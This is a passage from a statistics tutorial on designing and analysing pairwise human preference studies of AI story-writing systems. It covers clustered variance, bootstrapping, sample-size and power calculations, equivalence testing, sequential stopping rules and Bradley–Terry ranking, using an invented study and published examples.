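Clustering by worker, as Chakrabarty and colleagues clustered by reader, doesn't allow for repeated prompts, and clustering by prompt doesn't allow for repeated workers. To allow for both, the group can calculate the variance each way, add the two results and subtract the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice. In the invented study, this gives 1.75 + 1.42 − 1 = 2.17 times the ordinary variance, the same as adding the two increases in the design effect (0.75 and 0.42) to 1.

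The method needs many clusters, because with few the standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small. With 15 workers, the group should at least use a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value for worker clustering from 0.08 to about 0.10. With three workers, the totals always add up to zero, so the standard error depends on only two independent numbers.

A design with separate blocks allows an even simpler analysis. If each of five groups of three workers judges its own 20 prompts, no worker or prompt appears in two groups. Steen and Markert suggest averaging within such blocks and testing the averages, which are independent. But the invented example would have only five averages, and its p-value would be about 0.19. The approach suits Steen and Markert's study better because it had 20 blocks.

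### Resampling workers and prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and seeing how much the result changes. The ordinary version draws single votes, which breaks up the clusters. The two-way version, which Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses, draws workers and prompts instead:

1. Draw 15 workers at random from the 15, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
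2. Draw 100 prompts from the 100 in the same way.
3. Count each vote as many times as its worker was drawn, multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the example of a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times, whose shared rows each count six times.
4. Calculate A's win rate from these votes.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the win rates is the confidence interval.

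This bootstrap requires no model of workers' tastes and works for any statistic, including one that counts neutral votes as halves. But Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for data with two crossed sources of variation, and shows that this one counts the noise in single votes about three times.

This matters little when every worker and every item has hundreds of votes. Owen's main example has 100 million film ratings, but the invented study has only 2.4 decisive votes per prompt, so single-vote noise is a large part of the total variance. Owen's approximation puts the bootstrap variance at about 4.2 times that of independent votes. The correct figure is 2.2, so the interval would be nearly 40% too wide. As Owen suggests, the group could subtract twice the ordinary bootstrap variance from this estimate, though in some datasets this produces an impossible negative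 variance.

Having few workers is a problem here too. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method works as the numbers of clusters in both directions grow large, which is little reassurance with 15 workers. With three workers, one resample in nine would consist of the same person drawn three times.

For the invented study, the mixed model is probably the best main analysis, with two-way clustered standard errors as a check. If the two analyses lead to different conclusions about whether A is ahead, the group should report both and treat the result as uncertain.

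### Sharing out 300 votes

Analysis cannot recover information that the study did not collect. The table compares ways to distribute 300 votes across workers and prompts, again assuming that 20% of votes are neutral and that ρ is 0.05 for workers and 0.3 for prompts.

| Workers and pairs per worker | Prompts | Votes per pair | Design effect | Worth in independent votes | p-value if A wins 57.5% |
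|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 100 pairs | 100 | 3 | 5.37 | 45 | 0.32 |
| 15 workers, 20 pairs | 100 | 3 | 2.17 | 111 | 0.11 |
| 15 workers, 20 pairs | 300 | 1 | 1.75 | 137 | 0.08 |
| 60 workers, 5 pairs | 100 | 3 | 1.57 | 153 | 0.06 |
| 60 workers, 5 pairs | 300 | 1 | 1.15 | 209 | 0.03 |
| 300 workers, 1 pair | 300 | 1 | 1 | 240 | 0.02 |

Using more workers helps, and so does using more prompts with one vote each. In Steen and Markert's simulations, power dropped sharply when only a few workers took part. For the same number of judgements, power was always higher when each worker judged separate articles than when several workers judged the same ones. In small samples drawn from their real data, one judgement per summary reproduced the full study's results at least as well as several did.

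Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion about repeated judgements with professional translators as raters. They simulated studies by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings. When one study found a significant difference between two systems, they checked how often a second study ranked those systems in the same order. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Rankings were also much more stable when the same person rated every system's output for a document, which happens automatically in a pairwise study.

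In their results, equal workloads made rankings more stable for English–German, but very unequal workloads did so for English–Chinese. They attribute the English–Chinese result to its raters, who often disagreed about single documents but agreed about the systems overall. They still recommend equal workloads, which are the safer choice for crowd workers because their tastes aren't known in advance.

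The last row of the table is rarely practical, because every worker also needs training and checking. If each worker reads two practice pairs and four check pairs, 60 workers with five real pairs each read 660 pairs, compared with 390 for 15 workers with 20 each. With about the same amount of reading as the 60 workers, 25 workers could judge 20 real pairs each, which would be worth about 229 independent votes instead of the 60 workers' 209. The best workload on these assumptions is about 12 real pairs per worker, and anything from 10 to 20 is nearly as good. Adding prompts costs less than adding workers, because generating another 400 stories is cheap.

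### When to collect several votes per pair

A win rate only needs the average over all pairs, where errors on single pairs tend to cancel out. The simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) test something different, which is whether one model's answers match people's answers more closely than another's. In those simulations, 5 to 10 responses per item were often too few, and as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget than more items. This is because a model's score there depends on how people answered each item, so a poor estimate of the human answers distorts the score.

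Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, also recommend more raters per item for this kind of comparison. Their results support tracking workers too. In one dataset, the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch for toxicity. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to detect a difference between two models on most measures, but 1,000 to 2,500 were needed when it kept each batch's raters together.

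A story study still needs more than one vote per pair if the group wants to calculate agreement. Repeated votes also show whether neutral votes come from pairs that everyone finds close or from workers who disagree. If the group wants a verdict on individual pairs, for example to test an automatic judge, three votes per pair are the bare minimum.

The group can get some of both by collecting three votes on each of 25 prompts and one vote on each of another 225. These 300 votes are worth about 130 independent ones, compared with 137 if each vote were on a different prompt. An estimate of agreement from 25 pairs will be imprecise, but it should be enough to tell whether workers mostly agree or hardly agree. The group should choose the 25 prompts at random before collecting any votes, because adding votes only to pairs that look close would give those pairs extra weight in the win rate.

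## How many votes a study needs

Spreading 300 votes over more workers and prompts makes each vote more informative, but 300 may still be too few. The number a study needs depends mostly on how small a preference the researchers want to detect.

### The sample-size rule

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%.

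With n independent decisive votes, the standard error of A's win rate is about 0.5/√n when the race is close. The sign test is significant at the 5% level if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. If A's true preference margin is δ, the win rate varies from study to study around 0.5 + δ, and 90% of studies produce a figure no more than 1.28 standard errors below that. For 90% power, δ therefore has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

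δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the rule:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| A's true win rate | Preference margin | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power | All votes for 90% power if 20% are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,575 | 8,219 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,052 | 1,315 |
| 57.5% | 0.075 | 349 | 468 | 585 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 | 329 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 | 83 |

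Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The rule slightly overstates this number for lopsided contests. For a win rate of 65%, it gives 117 votes, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models judging medical answers, calculated about 114 for the same power.

If A's true win rate is 57.5%, the invented group needs about 468 decisive votes, or 585 votes in total. It collected 240 decisive votes, which gives about 64% power, so more than a third of studies of this size would miss the difference.

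The group shouldn't report 64% as the power of its study, though, because the 57.5% came from the same votes. Power calculated from a study's own result only restates the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives about 50% power, whatever the true margin is. Before collecting any votes, the group should set the margin in the formula to the smallest one it would care about.

### Votes that aren't independent

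The table assumes independent votes. On the last section's assumptions about how much workers and prompts differ, the 240 votes are worth only about 111 independent ones, and the power falls from 64% to about 35%. To get back to 90%, the group has to multiply the 468 votes by the design effect, which depends on how it shares them out:

| Design | Design effect | Decisive votes | All votes | Workers | Prompts |
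|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs per worker, three votes per pair | 2.17 | 1,016 | 1,270 | 64 | 423 |
| 20 pairs per worker, one vote per pair | 1.75 | 819 | 1,024 | 52 | 1,024 |
| 5 pairs per worker, one vote per pair | 1.15 | 538 | 673 | 135 | 673 |

The first design keeps the original layout and costs about $960 in pay instead of $225.

Giving the same 15 workers more pairs wouldn't be enough. If the correlation between one worker's votes is 0.05, that worker's votes count as at most 1/0.05 = 20 independent votes, however many they cast. Fifteen workers therefore provide the equivalent of at most 300 independent votes. Reaching 468 would take at least 24 workers, and in practice many more.

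### Most evaluations are too small

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference. They examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which people rated a new model and the best older one. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item.

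To find out what such designs can detect, they estimated power by simulation. For the invented study, it would work like this:

1. Assume a true win rate, a share of neutral votes, and how much workers and prompts differ.
2. Generate artificial votes for the planned number of workers and prompts.
3. Run the planned test on them, and note whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
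4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of successes is the power.

Card and colleagues based their assumptions on several large datasets of ratings. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, a study with three workers and 100 items had too little power to detect a difference between models smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, a very large gap between two competing systems. These results are for ratings, so they don't show how much power a pairwise study of the same size would have.

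Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose A's true win rate is 52%. With 240 independent decisive votes, A needs at least 136 for a significant result, a win rate of 56.7%. Any study that finds A significantly better will therefore report a margin more than three times the true one. Only about 9% of studies would find a significant difference, and roughly one in 20 of those would favour B. If researchers publish only the significant results, the published margins will be consistently exaggerated.

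Practice doesn't seem to have improved much. None of the recent papers that Mei and colleagues read used a power analysis, and their sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170 items. With one decisive vote per item, a study of 170 items has 90% power only if the true win rate is at least 62%.

There are exceptions outside text generation. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a pairwise study of 24 transcription systems. It found that 80 participants judging 30 pairs each would be enough to reach its target of 90% power, defined as the probability of recovering the right ranking rather than of finding one significant difference. It recruited 106 participants.

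### How close real comparisons are

Lee used the same formula to ask how often real comparisons are too close for the usual number of votes. The main data came from Chatbot Arena, where 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes each. To show how power grows with the number of votes, Lee repeatedly drew samples of a given size from each pair's existing votes and counted how often a test detected a difference.

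Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. Lee writes that such margins need at least 500 votes for 90% power, but a margin of 0.10 needs only 263. The 500 figure applies to the median of the six margins, 0.072, which needs about 507. Most of the pairs were easy to separate. Their median margin was 0.32, which needs only 26 votes.

The 17.6% is a rough guide at best. It comes from 34 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 35%. Arena voters are also self-selected users who write their own prompts, not paid workers. Lee points out that clear contests tend to attract more votes, so close ones may be underrepresented among pairs with many votes. A group comparing its new system with a slightly older version should expect a smaller margin than the typical Arena pair has.

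On BigCodeArena, a similar site for computer code, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins of at most 0.10. However, Lee included pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes, where the win rate is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction.

Lee also found that allowing for repeated prompts barely changed the standard errors. That is because nearly every prompt appeared only once for each pair of models. The check doesn't show that three votes on the same two stories are independent, and it didn't cover users who voted repeatedly.

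Lee suggests using a carefully chosen set of prompts to make differences easier to detect. The evidence is that models' win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, than on Chatbot Arena. Lee concludes that curated prompts produce larger margins, but the paper's figures don't clearly support this. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Chatbot Arena (0.321), as were the 10th and 25th percentiles. Choosing prompts that reveal differences may still help, but the group could then claim only that A is better on prompts of that kind.

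### Neutral votes and the total

Lee's main analysis drops ties. In a separate check, counting each tie as half a vote for both models lowered the 10th-percentile margin from 0.133 to 0.105, and counting ties against one model lowered it to 0.093. For these three margins, the paper gives the required votes as 186, 300 and 385, but the formula gives about 149, 239 and 304.

Even the corrected figures overstate how many votes a study needs when it uses half-votes. In the invented study, half-votes shrink the margin from 0.075 to 0.06, which raises the formula's result from 468 votes to 731. But the 731 includes neutral votes, while the 468 is the number left after dropping them. Half-votes also lower the variance, by 20% in this case, which reduces the 731 to 585. The group would have to collect the same total if it dropped neutral votes instead.

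### Why a small pilot is a shaky guide

Lee advises researchers to collect 30 to 100 decisive votes in a pilot, estimate the margin, and put it into the formula. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes. The estimated margin is 0.06, so the main study needs about 731 votes.

A pilot with 28 wins in 50 votes gives a very imprecise estimate of the true win rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 70%. If the true win rate is 70%, the main study would need 66 votes. At 52%, it would need 6,575, and at 50% no number would be enough. The interval also includes win rates at which the other model is clearly better. Doubling the pilot to 100 votes, with 56 wins, would only narrow the interval to between 46% and 66%.

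Lee reports a correlation of 0.93 between pairs' margins after their first 50 votes and their final margins. This shows that 50 votes are enough to distinguish lopsided contests from close ones, but not that they are enough to distinguish a margin of 0.03 from one of 0.08, even though the smaller margin requires seven times as many votes.

Pilots that overestimate the margin are also more likely to lead to a full study. If A's true win rate is 55%, more than a quarter of 50-vote pilots would show a rate of 60% or higher. The group would then plan for 263 votes or fewer, which gives a power of at most 37%. About as many pilots would show a rate of 50% or lower, and a group discouraged by that result might never run the main study.

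A better plan is to base the number of votes on the smallest margin worth detecting. If the group wouldn't switch to A for a win rate below 55%, it needs about 1,052 independent decisive votes. The pilot is useful for testing the questions, timing the task and estimating how many votes will be neutral. If A wins 45 of 50 votes in the pilot, the group can reasonably run a smaller study.

### Showing that two systems are about equal

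Suppose the group hopes to show that a cheaper system writes stories as coherent as B's. The votes split 126 to 114, like the relevance votes in the earlier example. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the stories are equally coherent, because a study can miss a real difference by collecting too few votes.

An equivalence test assumes that two systems differ by enough to matter unless the votes show otherwise. The group first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, for example any win rate between 45% and 55%. It then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the win rate is above 45% and the other of whether it is below 55%. If both are significant at the 5% level, the group can call the systems equivalent within that range. As *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) explains, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence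 interval lies inside the range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error.

For the 126 to 114 split, the 90% interval runs from about 47% to 58%, so the test fails. No result from 240 votes could have passed, because even with a split of 120 to 120, the interval extends about 5.3 percentage points on either side.

If the systems are equal, 90% power requires about 2.71/Δ² decisive votes, where Δ is the distance from 50% to the edge of the range. A range of 45% to 55% therefore needs 1,082 votes, and a range of 47% to 53% needs about 3,000. If one system's true share of votes is 52%, the 45% to 55% range needs about 2,400.

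The conclusion can depend heavily on the limit chosen for equivalence. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two models on a 5-point scale of sound quality and set the limit at 0.25 points. The average difference was 0.115, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed as equivalent. They would not have passed with a limit of 0.2. The interval lies entirely above zero, which suggests one model was slightly better. "Equivalent" here means the difference is too small to matter, so readers who think 0.2 points matter can reject the conclusion.

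The group should therefore set the range before it sees the votes and explain its choice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points. A limit based on what readers would notice or what a switch would save is easier to defend than one based on standard deviations. If the group instead picks the narrowest range its data can pass, it has only ruled out larger differences, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) acknowledges about its own limits.

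Researchers should decide in advance how to count neutral votes, because counting each one as half a vote for each side pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes equivalence easier to show.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Votes arrive gradually, so the group could check the p-value every day and stop once it drops below 0.05. For example, it could stop after 48 decisive votes if A led 32 to 16, which gives a p-value of 0.03. Stopping early would save money, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive above 5%.

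The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test at a planned sample size. If the systems are equal, A's share of the votes still fluctuates around one half, and each additional test is another chance to find it far enough from one half to be significant. If a group tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, before the lead can shrink again, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Even one extension, where the group doubles the sample because the first result wasn't significant, raises the chance to about 8%.

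*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that someone who keeps collecting data until an ordinary test rejects the null hypothesis will eventually reject it, even if it is true. The false positive rate can therefore climb toward 100% as votes are added and the test is repeated. Few people have the budget to continue that long, but milder versions of this practice are common. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012, in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

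Stopping early is fine if the test accounts for repeated checks of the results. The simplest way is to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Another method lets the group check the results after every vote. The group starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 for each vote for A and by 0.8 for each vote for B, and stops if the score reaches 40. If the systems are equal, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second score, with the multipliers swapped, is used to detect a lead by B. With both scores, the probability of a false positive is at most 5%, however often the group checks. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*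 (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind, with multipliers that adapt to the votes so far.

This freedom requires stronger evidence. After 138 votes for A and 102 for B, the first score would be only about 11, although the ordinary sign test gives a p-value of 0.024. If A's true win rate is 57.5%, the score takes about 380 decisive votes on average to reach 40, fewer than the 468 in the fixed plan. But about a quarter of studies would still have no answer after 468 votes, compared with 10% under the fixed plan, so the group needs a budget that can cover more votes.

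The guarantee also assumes independent votes. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) handle repeated answers from one person by treating each respondent, rather than each choice, as one unit. In their experiments, people choose between profiles, such as those of job applicants or asylum seekers. In common settings, the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and the average reduction in sample size often exceeded 25%. Their method relies on an approximation that improves with more respondents, so it suits a study with hundreds of workers better than one with 15.

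Stopping rules that don't depend on whether A is ahead avoid this problem. For example, the group doesn't know in advance how many votes will be neutral, so it can keep recruiting until it has its planned number of decisive votes.

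## Ranking several systems from pairwise votes

Win rates are hard to compare when systems have faced different opponents. A system that wins 60% of its votes against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, accounts for this by assigning each system a strength and calculating the expected win rate for any pair from their two strengths.

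### The Bradley–Terry model

If system A has strength α_A and system B has strength α_B, the chance that a decisive vote goes to A is

P(A beats B) = α_A / (α_A + α_B)

The ratio α_A/α_B is the odds that A beats B. In the invented study it is 138/102, or about 1.35. Only the ratio matters, so the group can set any one system's strength to 1 and measure the others against it.

Suppose the group adds a third system, C, and collects 240 decisive votes for each match-up:

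| Match-up | Votes | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 138 to 102 | 57.5% | 55.1% | 50% to 60% |
| B against C | 144 to 96 | 60% | 57.6% | 52% to 63% |
| A against C | 144 to 96 | 60% | 62.4% | 57% to 67% |

The fitted strengths are those that make the observed votes most probable. The group can find them by repeating a simple calculation:

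1. Give every system a strength of 1.
2. For each opponent a system faced, divide the number of votes in that match-up by the sum of the two strengths. Add up the results.
3. Divide the system's total wins by this sum to get its new strength.
4. Repeat with the new strengths until they stop changing.

A has 282 wins, B has 246 and C has 192. After one round, their estimated strengths are 1.175, 1.025 and 0.8. The estimates settle at 1.66 for A and 1.36 for B, with C's strength scaled to 1. At that point, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

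A's fitted lead over B is smaller than its lead in their direct votes because B did exactly as well against C as A did, which is indirect evidence that A and B are equal. The votes involving C also make the estimate more precise, but the p-value for A's lead over B still rises from 0.024 to about 0.06. Adding a third system can therefore change the conclusion about A and B even if the votes between them stay the same.

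These intervals assume independent votes. With the design effect of 2.17 from the earlier example, the interval for A against B widens to about 47% to 62%. The group can also resample workers and prompts and refit the model each time.

The intervals should be for differences in strength between systems, because errors in the estimated strengths are correlated. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn against judging significance from the intervals around individual strengths.

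A fitted ranking can contradict the direct vote between two items. Cattelan used Thurstone's model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution, to analyse 303 Vienna students' choices between six universities for a semester abroad. St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134, but the model put Barcelona slightly ahead (0.333 to 0.325) because Barcelona did better overall against the other four. The gap of 0.008 is far smaller than its standard error of about 0.04, so the data don't establish either order.

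### Which comparisons the model needs

Researchers don't have to compare every pair of systems, but a chain of comparisons must link all the systems. If they compared A only with B, and C only with D, they couldn't tell from the votes whether A is better than C. For the same reason, Cattelan notes, researchers can combine two pairwise studies only if at least one item appears in both.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected set of comparisons isn't always enough. If one system lost all its votes, its best-fitting strength would be zero, and the model would predict that it could never win. Ford proved the exact condition in 1957. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains, unique finite strengths exist only if a chain of wins leads from every system to every other, with each system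 in the chain having beaten the next at least once. When this condition isn't met, researchers can add a small penalty that keeps the strengths finite, though its size affects the result.

The choice of match-ups also affects precision. Nine match-ups can link ten systems in a chain, but the error grows with each link. With 240 decisive votes per match-up and evenly matched systems, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.13 between neighbours and 0.39 between the two ends. Comparing nine of the systems with the tenth as a shared baseline keeps every pair within two links and lowers the largest standard error to about 0.18.

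The model also assumes that each system has a single strength that applies in every match-up. If A's odds of beating B are 1.35 and B's odds of beating C are 1.5, then A's odds of beating C should be 1.35 × 1.5, or about 2, which is a win rate of 67%. The observed rate is 60%, a difference that chance could explain.

### Adding ties and presentation order

The basic model has no place for neutral votes. Davidson's version, from 1970, adds one number, δ, for how readily people call a tie. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, set it out, the chances of a vote for A, a vote for B and a tie are in the proportions

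α_A : α_B : δ√(α_A α_B)

In the invented study, α_A/α_B is still 138/102, and δ is 60/√(138 × 102), or about 0.51. Two equally strong systems tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), which is about 20%. Ties become rarer only slowly as the gap in strength grows. If one system were nine times as strong as the other, the model would still predict 13% ties.

Some researchers instead count each tie as half a win for each system and fit the basic model. This brings the estimated strengths closer together, in this case lowering their ratio from 1.35 to 168/132, or 1.27. If every match-up has the same number of votes, Davidson's model ranks the systems in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Researchers can then find the order by counting points and use the model to estimate the gaps between systems.

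Davidson's model assumes that two equally matched systems tie equally often whether both are strong or both are weak. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, shows that this assumption fails in chess. In 19,453 games between players with similar ratings, draws were more common when both players were stronger. Glickman's model therefore lets the tie rate depend on the two players' average strength. Story readers might also declare more ties between two strong systems. The group can check this by comparing the predicted and actual number of neutral votes in each match-up.

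In 1977, Davidson and Beaver accounted for presentation order by multiplying the strength of the item with the advantage by a constant. *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* (2017) uses this constant for home advantage, and in a story study it would apply to the story shown first. In the counterbalanced example, the position effect of 0.34 in log-odds corresponds to a constant of about 1.41, so being shown first raises a story's odds of being chosen by about 41%.

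The exact form of the position term probably matters little if the order is random. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) included a position term when a language model compared cover letters on several features. With random order, the letters' scores were almost the same whether the features shared one position effect or each had its own.

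### How Agents' Room ranked nine systems

Huot and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to rank human writers and eight versions of their story-writing software. The eight versions came from four designs, each tested with prompting alone and with further training. One design wrote the whole story in one go. The other three used agents that planned the story, agents that wrote it section by section, or both.

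Nine systems make 36 match-ups. With 55 prompts, five questions and one answer per question for each pair of stories, that gives 36 × 55 × 5 = 9,900 ratings, exactly the number in the study. Each match-up therefore had about 55 votes on each question, including ties, which is too few to separate two similar systems. Pooling votes across match-ups makes the comparisons more precise. If the model is correct and the votes are independent, each comparison among nine closely matched systems with 55 decisive votes per match-up is about as precise as one based on 248 direct votes.

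Readers preferred the human stories on every criterion, though the gap was smallest for language use. The versions with writing agents came next, and the two with further training ranked highest among them. The versions that only planned did poorly. Huot and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these versions used a single, simple agent to turn the plan into a story.

Length complicates the comparison. Stories from the writing agents averaged over 3,000 words, compared with about 1,400 for the human stories and 850 to 1,200 for the other versions. Huot and colleagues checked whether readers preferred longer stories and found that the longer one won about 51% of decisive votes. But this average includes match-ups in which the longer story may have been the worse one. For example, human stories beat much longer machine-written ones, while the writing agents beat much shorter ones. The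 51% also suggests that the writing agents' lead was modest, because 16 of the 36 match-ups set them against other versions of the software, whose stories were less than half as long.

### Estimating each worker's reliability

Bradley–Terry gives every vote the same weight, even if some workers guess. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model called BBQ that estimates a quality, q, for every worker. A worker with quality q judges according to the Bradley–Terry model with probability q, and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

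P(worker chooses A over B) = q × α_A / (α_A + α_B) + (1 − q) × ½

The input is a list of votes, each recording the worker, the two items shown and the item chosen. Researchers also supply mild starting assumptions about item strength and worker quality. The output is an estimated strength for each item, with its uncertainty, and a quality score from 0 to 1 for each worker.

The model starts with initial estimates of worker quality and item strength, and uses them to calculate the probability that each vote was a real judgement. It then raises the quality estimates of workers whose votes are probably real judgements, re-estimates the strengths giving those votes more weight, and repeats. Suppose a worker has a quality of 0.8 and one item should win 90% of the time. A vote for that item has an 88% chance of being a real judgement, compared with 44% for a vote for the other item.

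Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on human comparisons of language models and compressed images. They resampled each dataset many times and counted how often a method picked the same best item as it did on the full dataset. The table shows the results for their new image dataset, for which they screened some raters for quality.

| Method in Aczel and colleagues | All raters | Screened raters | Unscreened raters |
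|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry without rater quality | 75.1% | 98.9% | 24.3% |
| An earlier model with rater quality | 85.3% | 98.6% | 33.2% |
| BBQ | 99.3% | 99.8% | 61.9% |

BBQ helped most when some raters were careless, and screening those raters out worked about as well. The rest of the ranking hardly changed. These percentages measure stability, and a stable method can still be wrong. With unscreened raters, only BBQ correctly ranked the reference image first, which is better evidence. Stories can't be checked this way because they have no reference version that must be the best.

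BBQ would help little in the invented study because A and B are too evenly matched. Even a perfectly careful worker would choose A in only about 9 of 16 decisive votes, compared with 8 for someone who guesses. BBQ can estimate workers' reliability only if each worker sees enough pairs with a clear favourite.

A model that estimates worker quality from agreement may also give low scores to careful workers with unusual taste. In BBQ, estimated quality correlated with a worker's agreement with the final ranking, at 0.55 for screened raters and 0.72 for unscreened ones. Aczel and colleagues take this as validation, but the model calculates quality from that kind of agreement, so some correlation is inevitable. Some unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time. Someone who guesses should agree about half the time, so a rate well below that over many votes suggests different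 taste or a misunderstanding of the question.

Suppose ten of the 15 workers choose A 70% of the time because they like lively plots. The other five prefer tidy plots and choose A 32.5% of the time, so A's overall win rate is 57.5%. With enough votes, BBQ would treat the five as guessers and move its estimate towards 70%, which describes the majority's taste but not the whole readership's.

The group can guard against this by checking whether workers with low estimated quality also failed the check pairs. If those workers passed, the group should keep their votes at full weight and report that tastes differ. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found one unusual observer among 18 in a study of video processing. That person's opinions differed on three methods but followed a broadly similar pattern overall, and they kept the data.

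### When no common order exists

As a group, workers can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each worker is consistent. If one worker ranks the systems A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, each system beats the next by two votes to one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk explain that such cycles usually arise because the items differ in several ways and workers judge different pairs on different qualities. For example, A's plots might be livelier than B's, B's prose better than C's, and C's endings stronger than A's.

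Suppose A beats B 138 to 102, B beats C 138 to 102, and C beats A 130 to 110. A has 248 wins, B has 240 and C has 232, so Bradley–Terry ranks them A, B, C. It gives A a 52% win rate over C, even though C won 54% of the votes between them. Fitting the model produces the best-fitting set of strengths even if that set fits the votes poorly.

With three systems, the group can check the fit by hand. If one scale describes the votes, the log-odds around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) should add up to zero, apart from chance variation. Here they add up to 0.77 with a standard error of 0.23, which gives a p-value below 0.001. In the earlier three-system example, the sum was 0.30 with a similar standard error, so there was no real evidence against a common scale.

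Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, propose a more general test, SigRank. It asks whether the results line up with a ranking better than random results would. The test works like this:

1. Calculate the net margin in each match-up. A 138 to 102 result has a margin of (138 − 102)/240 = 0.15.
2. Find the scores whose differences come closest to these margins, and calculate the share of the squared margins that they explain.
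3. Keep the size of every margin but choose its direction at random, then repeat step 2.
4. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random results that fit a ranking at least as well as the real ones.

The scores explain 93% of the squared margins in the earlier three-system example and 6% in the cycle. But the 93% isn't significant, because half of all possible directions for those three margins would fit at least as well. The test needs more match-ups, or separate margins for different kinds of prompt.

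Luo and Liu give two examples with the same 16 comparisons among five items. In the first, the scores explain 86%, with a p-value of 0.0004. In the second, most results form cycles, and the scores explain 6%, with a p-value of 0.90. Bradley–Terry produces finite strengths only for the second example, because in the first no item beats a higher-ranked one. Fitted strengths are therefore not evidence of a real order.

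Luo and Liu also applied SigRank to votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping a separate margin for each language. For eight models related to LLaMA, a common ranking explained 80% of the squared margins, against 26% expected by chance, a highly significant result. For two models based on Pythia, one won 109 of 164 comparisons, and Bradley–Terry showed a clear difference. SigRank did not (p = 0.27 before correction), because some languages favoured the other model. Only seven languages had a clear direction, so the test had little power. Luo and Liu stress that a non-significant result doesn't rule out a ranking.

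A significant result also doesn't rule out cycles or guarantee a stable winner. SigRank found a ranking in the English votes, but removing 139 carefully chosen votes out of 20,670 replaced GPT-4 with Claude Instant at the top of the Bradley–Terry ranking.

### A system that wins most pairs can still be the worse choice

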